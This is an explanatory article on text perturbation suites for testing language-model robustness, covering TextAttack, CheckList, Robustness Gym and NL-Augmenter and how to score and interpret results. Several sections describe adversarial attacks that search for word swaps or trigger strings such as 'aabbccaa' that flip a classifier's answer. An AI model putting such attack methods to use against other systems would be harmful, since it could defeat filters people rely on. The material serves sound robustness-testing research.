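# Text perturbation libraries and robustness suites for language model evaluation

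## What a text perturbation suite measures

A text perturbation suite is software, or a published set of test items, for measuring how well a language model's answers hold up when the wording of its test changes. The tester takes an ordinary item, such as a film review that the model must judge positive or negative, makes a copy with a typo or a stray extra sentence, and compares the model's answers to the two. Each controlled change is called a perturbation, and a tester can also perturb the instruction that goes with an item. The comparison tests the model's robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) define a robust system as one that gives the same output when a change to the input should make no difference, and a correctly different output when it should.

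### One review, four perturbations

The Python Package Index page for *TextAttack*, a library for attacking language models, uses this film review as sample data: "take care of my cat offers a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema". *Take Care of My Cat* is the film's title. The correct answer on record, which researchers call the label, is "positive".

Swapping two letters, so that "refreshingly" becomes "refershingly", doesn't change a text's label, because readers still recognize the word easily. Moradi and Samwald tested this kind of assumption by having 20 participants each compare 30 altered texts with their originals. The alterations were mild: misspellings and other character noise, a repeated word, or a verb in the wrong number or tense. The participants judged 94% of the altered texts understandable and unchanged in meaning.

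Swapping in a good synonym should be just as safe. Replacing "refreshingly" with "pleasantly" makes the praise slightly fainter, but it is still praise. Code can pick bad synonyms, however. One TextAttack recipe replaces a word with a neighbour in an embedding space, a numerical map that places words of similar use close together. On one try it turned the review into "taking care of my cat offers a pleasantly different slice of asiatic kino", and on another into "take care of my cat offerings a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema". Both copies kept the label "positive", which is probably fair. But in a different sample review, which praises a film so huge that words "cannot adequately describe" it, the same recipe replaced "cannot" with "significant", which made the clause meaningless.

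Moradi and Samwald gave participants texts altered by deleting words, substituting synonyms, adding or removing negations, and shuffling word order. Of these texts, 39% still made sense with their original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. The figures pool all four edits, so the effect of synonym substitution alone is unclear. Still, it seems unwise to run a synonym test without reading the altered texts.

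Negation is a label-changing perturbation, one meant to change the correct answer in a known way. If the film "does not offer a refreshingly different slice", the correct answer becomes "negative". The typo was label-preserving, because the original answer was still correct afterwards. Negation does not always reverse the answer, though. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor", and "This aircraft is not private" is neutral with or without the "not".

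Whether a perturbation preserves the label depends on the item and the task as well as on the edit. Adding "The cinema has two screens" to a film review does not change the review's label, because the sentence expresses no opinion of the film. The same edit can change the label on another task. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) added random web links to film reviews, but they made no such additions when the task was to judge whether two questions are equivalent, because extra text may alter how similar the questions are.

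### What ordinary accuracy can hide

Researchers usually split a collection of labelled texts into a training part and a test part, and report accuracy, the share of test items that the model answers correctly. According to *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), it was still common practice to report only accuracy. Both parts come from the same source, so a model can score well by learning surface cues, which predict the label in this collection but don't make it correct. For example, if nearly every training review that contains "refreshingly" is positive, nearly every test review that contains it will be too, and a model that has learned only which words tend to accompany praise can label most of them correctly without understanding the sentences.

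When Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE*, a widely used collection of nine English language tasks, they already knew that crowd-written data often lets models succeed without solving the intended task. To check their own hand-written diagnostic items, which ask how two sentences relate, they trained two simple classifiers that saw only the second sentence. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance on a three-way question, so at least the second sentence alone did not give away the answer.

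Ribeiro and colleagues supply the clearest case of accuracy misleading. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, after training both on film-review sentences. The models reached 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary validation items. About 18% of those items contain a negation, and on these the scores were still 91.5% and 93.9%. Anyone looking at the numbers would conclude that both models cope with "not". Then the group generated simple sentences from templates. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Where neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. (The models did worse still where the correct answer was "neutral", but that comparison is unfair to them, because their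 training data had only two labels.)

These sentences are about airlines and the models had trained on films, so the change of subject could explain the models' errors. A perturbed copy rules out that explanation. It shares the original's subject, style and vocabulary and differs only in the edit, so if the model gets the original right and the copy wrong, the edit caused the error. A model that relies on praise words answers "positive" to both the review of *Take Care of My Cat* and its negated copy, and is wrong about the copy.

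A text perturbation suite can also measure how often a model's answer changes when it should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in pairs of questions that a model had to judge equivalent or not. They counted a failure when the answer changed and the model's probability for it moved by more than 0.1. BERT failed on 18.2% of pairs and RoBERTa on 12.0%. This test needs no labels, only the assumption that a typo should not change the answer.

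Neither label-preserving nor label-changing perturbations are enough alone. A model that answers "positive" to everything passes every label-preserving test because its answers never change. Only its plain accuracy or a label-changing perturbation will reveal the problem. A failure on a perturbed copy shows that the model is sensitive to the edit, but not why, which is another reason to check that the copy still reads as language.

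### Transformations, attacks and scores

A transformation is code that applies one kind of perturbation to any text without querying the model under test. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same criterion to distinguish transformations from adversarial attacks, which need the model's prediction scores to search for a perturbation that makes that particular model answer wrongly.

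*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) breaks every attack into four parts. A transformation generates candidate edits, such as near-synonyms for a word. Constraints discard candidates that stray too far from the original text, for instance those that change a word's part of speech. A search method decides which edits to try next, often starting with the words that most affect the model's answer. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, typically by checking whether the predicted label has flipped. In the paper's opening example, a BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. The attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier switches to negative with 100% confidence.

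Attacks produce far lower scores than random noise does. Morris and colleagues trained a small neural network on 3,000 film-review sentences. It scored 77.30% on ordinary items, 59.01% under an attack that only makes typos, and 2.23% under the synonym attack just described. The 2.23% score doesn't estimate how often real reviews would defeat the model, because the attack keeps trying swaps until it finds one that works. Moradi and Samwald object to attacks on the grounds that they are worst cases that seldom occur in real use. This objection is weaker when someone, such as a spammer, has a motive to fool the model.

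An attack exploits the weaknesses of one model, so its output is hard to reuse on others. To build one set of items for many models, testers run the attack against a surrogate model, a stand-in for the models they will test later. Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models as surrogates for *Adversarial GLUE*, and their automatic filter kept only items that all three misclassified.

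A tester can also score a model on a subpopulation, the subset of existing items that share a feature, without altering any text. Examples are the 18% of film-review sentences that contain a negation and reviews under 50 words. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) call the code that selects such subsets "filters". These filters are unrelated to human filtering, in which people check each perturbed item and remove those that fail. In human rating, people score the quality of the perturbed texts, but every item stays in the test.

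Perturbation suites commonly report two scores. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed items. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly in every version it is shown. If a model gets 90 of 100 reviews right as written and 80 right with a typo added, the accuracy drop is 10 points. Worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. It is 80% if the 10 reviews the model got wrong as written are among the 20 it got wrong with the typo, and 70% if the two sets of errors don't overlap.

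A small drop in score can make a weak model look better than it is. Moradi and Samwald inserted a stray letter into questions that models had to classify by the type of answer required. RoBERTa's score fell 13.9 points, from 93.1 to 79.2, while the score of ELMo, a smaller and older model, fell only 4.4 points, from 84.8 to 80.4. But on the perturbed questions, ELMo scored only 1.2 points higher than RoBERTa.

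### From forerunners to suites

Edward Ma released nlpaug in 2019 for data augmentation, which means making extra training examples from existing ones. Its PyPI page lists simulated keyboard typos, scanning errors, synonym and antonym swaps, and translation into another language and back. Robustness testers could use most of these edits unchanged, though such libraries don't separate edits that preserve an example's label from edits that change it, as an antonym swap can.

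CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, did that sorting. An invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation, which should leave the model's answer unchanged. A directional expectation test applies a perturbation with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test 34.6% of the time when negative phrases like that were added. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples written from scratch, like the negation templates above. In a trial with 18 practitioners, those who had CheckList's list of language abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 serious bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

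TextAttack, from 2020, brought 16 published attacks into one framework. Until then, each attack had its own code, and researchers often evaluated attacks on different models and samples, which made fair comparison hard.

From here on, "suite" means any toolkit, benchmark or framework that people use to test robustness to text perturbations. Robustness Gym, TextFlint and NL-Augmenter, all from 2021, are software toolkits that generate perturbed items on demand. AdvGLUE, from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), is a fixed benchmark, a published set of perturbed items that is the same for every model. HELM (2022) and PromptBench (2023) include perturbations in broader frameworks for evaluating language models.

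A toolkit works on the tester's own data, but two testers with different settings get different items, and perhaps no one has read either set. With a fixed benchmark, people can check each item once and later scores are comparable, but the items don't get harder as models improve.

### The tasks, and the models that took them

Four tasks recur in the early suites. The first three rows below correspond to GLUE datasets: SST-2 for sentiment, Quora Question Pairs (QQP) for duplicate questions, and MNLI for natural language inference, which concerns whether one sentence follows from another. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the news stories usually used for named entity recognition.

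| Task | Example | Correct answer | Effect of an added "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." | Positive | Usually reverses it |
| Duplicate questions | "How many people are there in England?" with "What is the population of England?" | Duplicates | In one question only, breaks the match |
| Natural language inference | "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn." Does it follow that Severn said the people were not welcome there? | Yes (entailment) | Usually turns entailment into contradiction |
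| Named entity recognition | "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." | U.N.: organisation; Ekeus: person; Baghdad: location | None |

The early suites assumed a model fine-tuned for a single task, such as BERT or RoBERTa. These models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. A researcher then fine-tunes them by training them further on labelled examples of one task, about 67,000 sentences for SST-2. The resulting classifier takes a review with no instructions and returns scores for "positive" and "negative". It can't do other tasks, so the researcher fine-tunes another copy to detect duplicate questions.

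Today's models follow written instructions, so one model can do all four tasks in the table without task-specific training. The TextAttack documentation now includes an example, a prompt that begins "Classify the following piece of text as `positive` or `negative`" and ends with the review. The instruction is itself text, so a tester can put the typo there. The model answers in free text, so someone must decide whether "mostly favourable" counts as "positive". The argument about shared sources is also somewhat weaker, since the model may not have trained on the matching half of the dataset, although it may well have seen the test items in its training text.

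In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, T5, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, and all five averaged between 90.39 and 93.16 on unperturbed GLUE tasks. These scores are close to saturation, where most models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Perturbed items can saturate in the same way. Older perturbation methods are still used on newer models, though. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's typos, synonym replacements and other perturbations to large language models.

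## Choosing the kind of test: Robustness Gym

Around 2021, the kind of perturbation test people ran often depended on the software they used. TextAttack users ran attacks, while CheckList users filled in templates but could not run attacks. Goel and colleagues built Robustness Gym to offer four kinds of test through one interface, so that testers could choose the kind they needed and compare the results side by side.

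### The four kinds of test

In one example of natural language inference, the first sentence, called the premise, is "A man in a red jacket is repairing a bicycle outside a shop", and the second, called the hypothesis, is "A man is outside". The hypothesis follows from the premise, so the label is "entailment".

For a subpopulation test, the tester might group this pair with others whose hypothesis is much shorter than the premise. If the tester has saved the model's earlier answers, this needs no new model runs, though someone has to write the rule that picks the pairs. The result shows where errors cluster but gives little evidence about the cause, because pairs with short hypotheses may also have plainer vocabulary or a different mix of correct answers.

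A transformation, such as misspelling "bicycle" as "bicylce", requires one more model run for each altered copy. It lets the tester see whether the edit itself causes errors, as long as the original label is still correct.

An attack takes far more computation, because the attacking program queries the model after each trial edit and may need many queries to produce a single pair. It shows whether someone trying to fool the model could find a wording that does. Goel and colleagues give the example of a nonsense string, "aabbccaa", which makes a model predict "positive" when it appears at the end of a review. Once an attacker has found such a string, adding it to every review needs no further search, so the string then works like any other transformation.

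An evaluation set is a separate collection of items, which the tester either downloads or writes. HANS, a public set for natural language inference, is designed to catch models that predict "entailment" whenever the two sentences share words. A pair of this kind would be "The man by the shop repaired the bicycle" and "The shop repaired the bicycle". Running a ready-made set takes little effort, but writing a new one is slow. A low score means that the model's accuracy does not carry over to the new material, but the cause may be hard to identify because the material can differ in subject, style and labelling habits all at once.

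### One pair, from raw text to report

Robustness Gym splits the work into four steps, and the bicycle pair can go through all of them. If the tester suspects that a model predicts "entailment" when the two sentences are of similar length, this pair would be a hard one, because the hypothesis follows from the premise but is much shorter.

The tester starts with a CachedOperation, which computes facts about each item and stores them next to it. Here it runs spaCy, a language-processing library, to split the premise into 13 words and the hypothesis into 4. A CachedOperation can also store grammatical parses or the identities of the people a text mentions, which take much longer to compute than word counts and which several later tests may need.

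Next, the tester uses a SliceBuilder to create a "slice", the toolkit's word for any set of items to score, whichever kind of test produced it. The tester writes a short function that returns the difference in length, which is 9 for this pair, and asks for the pairs in the top 10%. According to the Robustness Gym documentation, a SliceBuilder also returns a grid of zeros and ones that records which items are in which slice.

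A tester can chain SliceBuilders. For example, Goel and colleagues suggest enlarging the length slice with Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces words with synonyms and inserts, moves or deletes words at random. These edits can make an example's label wrong. If the code deletes "outside" from the premise, the man is repairing "a bicycle a shop", and it no longer follows that he is outdoors, but the copy keeps the label "entailment". Testers have to catch such errors themselves.

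A TestBench stores the slices under a version number such as 0.1.0, which the tester raises when the slices change. It also records each slice's source dataset and the SliceBuilders that made it, so a colleague can trace how the items were made. This partly addresses the complaint that two people using the same toolkit end up with different items.

Finally, the toolkit turns the TestBench into a Robustness Report, with one row for each slice. Goel and colleagues had a reason to standardize reporting. In September 2020 they collected the documentation pages of all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and only 6% contained any evaluation results. Their sample report covers a BERT model on SNLI, a large collection of inference pairs. These are some of its rows:

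| Slice | Kind of test | Pairs (rounded) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SNLI test pairs | Evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| "Not" or similar in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 109 | 90.8% |
| "Not" or similar in the premise | Subpopulation | 39 | 79.5% |
| Easy Data Augmentation | Transformation | 9,840 | 82.3% |
| Synonym substitution | Transformation | 9,840 | 75.4% |
| Keyboard typos | Transformation | 9,140 | 65.8% |
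| BAE, a word-replacement attack | Attack | 2,920 | 80.3% |

The report also compares the mix of the model's answers with the mix of correct ones. With typos in the text, BERT answered "contradiction" for 44% of pairs, although only a third of all pairs were contradictions. So the typos pushed BERT towards one answer, rather than only making it guess at random.

Oddly, BERT did better under the attack than under random typos, so an attack is not necessarily the hardest test. Goel and colleagues do not explain this result. The attack may have had tighter limits on what it could change, and it covered fewer pairs.

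### Which test to run next

Goel and colleagues advise choosing the kind of test based on the task, the goal, the available resources and the results of earlier tests. They say there is no "silver bullet". They did not check whether people who follow this advice find more faults.

The task partly determines which tests to use. Researchers already knew that inference models struggle with negation, so it is a sensible first test for those models. A test based on word overlap needs two texts, so it can't be used on a single film review. Public evaluation sets are convenient for well-studied tasks, but developers who keep testing on the same set can end up fitting their models to it.

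I think most testers would agree that the goal matters more than anything else on the list. Someone who runs a spam filter should put attacks first, because spammers will search for wordings that get through. Someone worried about bias can look at subpopulations that mention particular groups, or use a ready-made set such as Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how a model works out who a pronoun refers to. Paraphrases and outside datasets are the natural choice for the broader worry that a model has learned quirks of its training data.

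Budget also affects the choice of test. Goel and colleagues recommend subpopulations for evaluators without a GPU and warn them against attacks. The same ranking holds for a model behind a paid API, where every extra query costs money. If the data are hard to get, as with clinical notes, transformations can produce more test examples from a small dataset. They also take less labour than writing new items by hand.

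As results come in, Robustness Gym recommends moving from easy tests to hard ones and from broad subsets to narrow ones. Someone testing a question-answering system might compare long and short inputs first and test questions about the Beatles later. Old tests are worth keeping because rerunning them after every change to the model shows whether an improvement in one place has broken something elsewhere. Software engineers call this regression testing.

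### Three hours with a commercial model

Goel and colleagues tried the whole workflow on one real system, Salesforce's commercial sentiment model Einstein. Several of them worked at Salesforce's research arm. During a three-hour video call with a member of the Einstein team, one of the researchers shared a screen and ran every test on an ordinary laptop. They could only send the model texts and read its predictions.

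The team mainly wanted to know about bias, so it began with subpopulations of its own data that contained words for identity groups. The model did no worse than average on the subpopulations for nine such words. The team then sorted texts by topic, and performance fell by as much as 18% on some topics. It fell by 6% under four transformations that imitated typing errors and paraphrased the text, and by 5% on an open-source sentiment dataset from outside the company. Across all 172 subpopulations tested, performance "degraded significantly" on 12.

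The case study shows that a tester with a laptop and no inside access can run this many tests in one sitting. It also gave the team something to follow up, since they had checked identity words before but apparently not topics. It is much weaker evidence that the toolkit is easy to use, because the user rated it 5 out of 5 for ease of use after watching one of its makers operate it. The user also rated attacks 5 out of 5 for usefulness, although the paper's account of the session lists no attack. CheckList's trial had 18 participants and a comparison group, while this study had one user's ratings and no comparison group. The weakness on certain topics in Einstein is not evidence about any other sentiment model.

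### Weak spots that appear by luck

Chance could also account for some of the 12 subpopulations out of 172. Suppose a sentiment model gets 90% of reviews right whatever their topic, and a tester sorts reviews into 172 subsets of 40. A subset has 36 right answers on average, but the binomial formula puts the chance of 32 or fewer at about 4%. About seven of the 172 subsets would therefore appear to show a drop of 10 points or more, even though the model has no weak spots.

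Twelve is more than seven, so some of Einstein's weak spots may be real. But that depends on the sizes of the subsets and the test behind the word "significantly", and Goel and colleagues give neither. Even the 18% drop is hard to interpret without the sizes. If each subset had 20 reviews, about two of the 172 would fall by 20 points or more by chance. If each had 40, only about one search in 15 would turn up a drop that large.

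The same doubt applies to the 39 pairs with a negated premise in the SNLI report. BERT got 31 of them right, where its overall accuracy would predict about 35. For a single subpopulation, the chance of a result that bad by luck is roughly 2%, but the report has nine, and the chance that at least one of them looks this bad is about 18%. There was a prior reason to suspect negation, which makes a real weakness more plausible, but BERT had no trouble with negated hypotheses.

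If a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*m*. That is over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100 (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). Robustness Gym makes it easy to run hundreds, and Goel and colleagues expect testers to "sift through a large number of slices" in the early stages, but their workflow has no step that corrects for the number of tests. Slice Finder, the tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), already had such a step. It gives a search a fixed allowance of risk and decides how much of it each new test may use.

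Another remedy is to search for weak spots in one part of the data and then check them on the rest. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tried this on answers to questions about long documents from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They compared error rates for 34 properties of the questions, and 20 showed a gap of 10 points or more. Only one gap passed an ordinary significance test, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions. None was significant after correcting for the 34 properties tested.

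*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) describes how testers who guard more strictly against false alarms miss more real weaknesses. Repantis and colleagues measured this by planting a real gap in simulated data, with 55 to 80 items to search and about as many to check. Their procedure confirmed a 15-point gap in fewer than 10% of runs. The gap had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for the procedure to catch it in 80% of runs. So for most testers the best protection is probably to choose a few large subsets beforehand.

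### Two larger studies

Chance is a smaller worry in Goel and colleagues' experiment on named entity linking, which used 100,000 mentions from Wikipedia. The task is to match a name to the right Wikipedia page. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", for example, the first Lincoln is a car maker and the second a city in Nebraska. An academic system called Bootleg beat Microsoft's commercial service by 12 points, and Microsoft's service beat Google's and Amazon's by more than 16. All the systems did worse on rare names. Goel and colleagues concede that their choice of subpopulations may favor Bootleg, since they took them from the paper that introduced it, which shares an author, Christopher Ré, with their own.

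On a second, smaller dataset, a simple rule that always picks the most popular candidate beat all three commercial services by 1.7 points. Scores were also much lower on sentences where no name was capitalized than on sentences where every name was. Google scored 38.2% on the first group and 54.1% on the second, and Microsoft scored 35.7% and 66.0%. The two groups contain different sentences, so something other than capitalization may explain part of the gap. A transformation that put the same sentences into lower case would have isolated the effect of capitalization.

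The other experiment compared seven news summarization systems. Every system did worst on articles whose human-written summary leaves out most of the content. On articles whose summaries use the most new wording, T5, which writes its own sentences, scored 9 points below its overall score, and so did a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Goel and colleagues suspect the scoring method, which counts the words a system's summary shares with the human one, and they seem right to. A copying system is bound to score badly when the human summary avoids the article's words, and T5 may have lost points for good summaries that used different words.

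### Borrowed edits and ageing code

Neither of these studies altered any text. To do that, Robustness Gym mostly uses transformations from nlpaug and attacks from TextAttack, so any bad edits those libraries make end up in its tests, including the kind of synonym swap that turned "cannot" into "significant". Testers can write their own transformations, but then the toolkit only handles the bookkeeping.

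The code looks abandoned, although the home page of the Robustness Gym documentation still describes the project as "under active development". Safety CLI's *Robustnessgym* page lists version 0.1.3, from September 2021, as the latest release. In Ecosyste.ms' *robustness-gym/robustness-gym issues and pull requests*, a listing from about late 2024, the newest entry was already more than a year old. The open reports included two from users who said they could not import the package or part of it. Another, from Jesse Vig, one of the toolkit's authors, says that transformations do not get added to slices in DevBench, the later code's counterpart to TestBench.

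The design is easy to copy without the package, because a slice is just a dataset that a short script can score. This still requires a good supply of transformations, and NL-Augmenter has many more than Robustness Gym.

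## Choosing general transformations: NL-Augmenter

NL-Augmenter is a library of 117 transformations and 23 filters, mostly contributed by volunteers. In 2021 its 14 organisers, from companies and universities including Google and Carnegie Mellon, asked researchers to submit code that alters text and offered them co-authorship of a paper in return. The library therefore gives testers a very wide choice of edits, but contributors didn't write them to a common standard of output.

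### How the collection came together

Dhole and colleagues required contributors to NL-Augmenter to open a pull request by August 31, 2021, and offered authorship to everyone whose code was accepted. The final paper has 125 authors. The organisers reasoned that language is too varied for a few simple edits to capture, so many people would have to pool their ideas. They cited BIG-bench, a collection of language model tests built by open submission, as a precedent.

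Each submission received two public, signed reviews, and a committee made the final decision. Reviewers checked whether the code was correct and complete, whether the proposal was clear, and whether the transformation "plausibly generates what it aims to generate". That is a low standard, though probably a fair one for a volunteer project. A reviewer who reads the code for a synonym swap can confirm that it looks up words and replaces them, but someone has to run it and read the output to see what it does to a particular film review.

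According to the repository's instructions, many early submissions involved word endings, character changes or random noise, so Dhole and colleagues asked for other kinds of transformations and promised to feature the three most creative. This approach encourages variety but is unlikely to produce even coverage, because nobody was assigned to fill the less interesting gaps.

The library was also meant from the start for both making extra training data and testing robustness, and testing needs more accurate labels. A model will probably still learn the task if 5% of the altered training examples have the wrong label, but the same error rate in a test lowers a perfect model's score by 5 points.

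### Inside one submission

The instructions for new contributors are to copy an existing transformation and edit it. The suggested starting point is ButterFingersPerturbation, which imitates typing errors by replacing letters with ones from neighbouring keys. It might turn the review from the first section into "take care of my cay offers a refreahingly different slice of asian cinema".

Each transformation uses an interface that fixes its input and output formats. ButterFingers uses the simplest one, which takes a sentence and returns a list of altered sentences. Other interfaces handle formats such as a passage with a question and its answers. The code also declares the tasks the edit suits, the languages it supports, and keywords describing it. For ButterFingers, the tasks include text classification, the only language is English, and the keywords include "noise", "rule-based" and "highly-meaning-preserving".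 A tester can use all three declarations to make a shortlist without running any transformations.

A method called `generate` performs the transformation. For ButterFingers, it goes through the sentence letter by letter and has a small probability of replacing each letter with one near it on the keyboard.

The share of reviews that are altered depends on both the typo probability and the length of the reviews. The film review has 61 letters. If each has a 5% chance of being changed, the review gets about three typos on average, and only about one copy in 23 comes out unchanged. At 1%, 54% of copies come out unchanged. A review of 1,000 letters would almost always change even at 1%, so the same setting can alter nearly every item in a collection of long reviews and perhaps half of a collection of short ones.

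Contributors then add at least five pairs of original and altered text to a test file "so that no one breaks your code inadvertently", according to the instructions. These pairs catch later changes in the code's behavior, but they can't show that the edits are good, because a bad edit passes the test as long as the code reproduces it.

A filter, which selects a subpopulation, is written the same way, with a method called `filter` that returns True or False for each item. A filter that selects reviews under 50 words would return True for the *Take Care of My Cat* review.

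With the sentence interface, `generate` never receives the label. ButterFingers doesn't need it, but an edit that inserts "not" may have to change the label from "positive" to "negative", and the code has no way to do that. If the tester scores the edited copy against the old label, a model that handles the negation correctly is marked wrong. The interface allows such edits, so the tester has to check for them.

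### Tags for meaning, grammar and naturalness

Dhole and colleagues also tagged the transformations by their properties, including whether the output keeps the original's meaning, grammar and naturalness. For example, the tag for meaning can be "always preserved" or "possibly changed".

A transformation can have some of the three properties and lack others. One transformation in the library reorders sentences to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have." This keeps the meaning and arguably the grammar, but hardly anyone writes like that. Keyboard typos also keep the meaning and are very natural, since people make them all the time, but they damage the spelling. The right tag to filter on therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Naturalness matters for testing how a customer service model copes with real messages, so it might make sense to leave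 out the Yoda transformation. The same transformation might be a good first choice for testing whether a model relies on familiar word order.

Tasks differ too. The organisers' own example is that changing "happy" to "very happy" matters more for sentiment analysis than for summarization.

The tags have a weakness: they are judgements about what the code should do. "Always preserved" is a strong claim to make, without measuring the output, about a program that will run on text its author has never read.

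### The experiment on four classifiers

Dhole and colleagues demonstrated the library by running transformations against four classifiers, each for a different dataset. Three of the datasets come from GLUE: SST-2 for sentiment, QQP for duplicate questions and MNLI for inference. The fourth, IMDB, contains paragraph-length film reviews. For each transformation, they perturbed 20% of the validation data and recorded the drop in accuracy.

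The experiment tests only one model per dataset, which limits the conclusions. If a transformation hurts performance more on MNLI than on IMDB, the cause could be the task, the length of the texts or the particular classifier. Because no two models were tested on the same dataset, the results also can't show which models are more robust. They are mainly useful for evaluating the transformations.

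The paper groups the results by the level of language each edit changes. On MNLI, character-level edits lowered the classifier's score by 31 points on average, and lexical edits, which change whole words, lowered it by 4.4. At first glance, the classifier handles new words much better than changed letters.

But the character-level average comes from one transformation, while the lexical average comes from 30. The 31-point drop isn't a fluke of which sentence pairs were sampled, since a fifth of MNLI's validation set is nearly 2,000 pairs. It shows only that one edit, at one setting, does a lot of harm to one classifier. Another character-level edit, or the same one with fewer typos, could do much less, so the average shouldn't be taken as a fact about character-level edits in general.

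The lexical average has the opposite problem. It would be the same if all 30 transformations lowered the score by about 4.4 points, or if four lowered it by 33 points each and the other 26 had no effect. The choice of transformation would matter little in the first case but be crucial in the second. A tester who wants to use these results needs the individual rows, with the group averages as a rough guide to them.

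### Reading a drop beside the transformation rate

Many transformations leave some items unchanged. An edit that rewrites numbers does nothing to a sentence without numbers, and a synonym swap does nothing when it finds no synonym. An accuracy drop is therefore hard to interpret without the transformation rate, which is the share of items the code changed.

One result in the paper's tables is a drop of 5.83 points with 67% of items changed. The other 33% are identical in both versions of the test, so a model that gives the same answer to the same text can't lose accuracy on them. The whole drop therefore comes from the changed items, where accuracy falls by 5.83 / 0.67, or about 8.7 points.

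In general, if *D* is the reported drop and *r* is the transformation rate as a fraction, the drop on changed items is *D* / *r*. Dividing by *r* can reverse the ranking of two transformations. Suppose a second edit causes a drop of only 4 points but changes 20% of items. Its drop on changed items is 20 points, more than twice that of the first edit.

Dividing by the share of pairs each edit changes could also shrink the gap between character and lexical edits on MNLI. If the lexical edits changed 15% of pairs on average, their 4.4 points would come to about 29 points on changed pairs. That is close to the character edit's 31, assuming that edit changed every pair. The true rates may be very different, but 31 and 4.4 can't be compared until each is divided by its rate.

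The correction has limits:

- It describes only the items that the code could change, which may be unusual. Sentences with numbers in them might be harder than the rest to begin with, so 8.7 points is not a forecast of what would happen if the edit somehow reached every item.
- It magnifies noise when the rate is low. SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, so a 20% sample has about 174. An edit that changes a tenth of them changes 17, and then a single answer moves the corrected drop by about 6 points.
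- It makes no difference to a comparison of models on one transformation. The code never consults the model, so with the same settings it changes the same items for everyone, and dividing every drop by the same number leaves the ranking as it was. It matters when someone compares transformations, or averages over several of them.

The corrected figure is also still a net loss, because an edit can also make a wrong answer right. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a toolkit from IBM Research, reports that swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in a set of science questions left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, although about 50 of its answers changed.

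The rate also helps catch mistakes. A drop cannot be larger than its rate, because only changed items can go from right to wrong. One entry in the SST-2 results has a rate of 0 and a drop of 94 points. The perturbation cannot have caused that drop, even if the rate was rounded down to zero, because a rate that small would allow a drop of less than a point.

The most likely explanation is a failed run. Models of this kind score around 94% on SST-2, so a drop of 94 points would put accuracy on the perturbed set at about zero, which a script might record if the transformation had returned no items. Whatever the cause, the entry doesn't belong in an average, because among ten transformations it would add more than 9 points to the mean drop by itself.

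### Meaning preserved, accuracy lost

On MNLI, transformations tagged "always preserved" for meaning caused an average drop of 11.2 points, while those tagged "possibly changed" caused a drop of 4.8. One would expect the reverse, because an edit that changes the meaning sometimes makes the recorded label wrong, and the model should then lose points even for correct answers.

Dhole and colleagues had doubts about the reliability of the tags, and bad tagging could produce this pattern. If contributors overestimated how well their own edits preserved meaning, some transformations tagged "always preserved" would actually change the meaning of items.

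Other explanations don't require any of the tags to be wrong. A typo can preserve the meaning for a person and still make the text harder for a language model, because models read text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments. Typos and similar noise belong in the "always preserved" group, and the character-level result suggests that at least one such edit was very damaging.

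The transformation rate could also be responsible. An edit that changes most items will cause a larger drop than an equally harmful one that changes few, and "possibly changed" does not indicate how many items an edit changes.

The scoring may also hide some of the damage in the "possibly changed" group. If an edit turns an entailment pair into a contradiction but the label stays "entailment", a model that overlooks the edit answers "entailment" and is marked correct. The drop is then small because the model is insensitive, which is the fault a label-changing test should expose. I doubt that the averages alone are enough to separate these explanations. That would take the rates, the rows for each transformation and some reading of the altered pairs.

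Tran tried to replace this kind of tag with a measurement. The perturber toolkit has 68 perturbations, and Tran asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each altered text still meant the same as the original. Changes to layout and padding scored the maximum of 1.00, while word-level edits, including typos and synonyms, scored 0.74. The average across all the perturbations that Tran considers natural and meaning-preserving was 0.67. A set that deliberately changed the content scored 0.15, so the model could at least distinguish the two groups.

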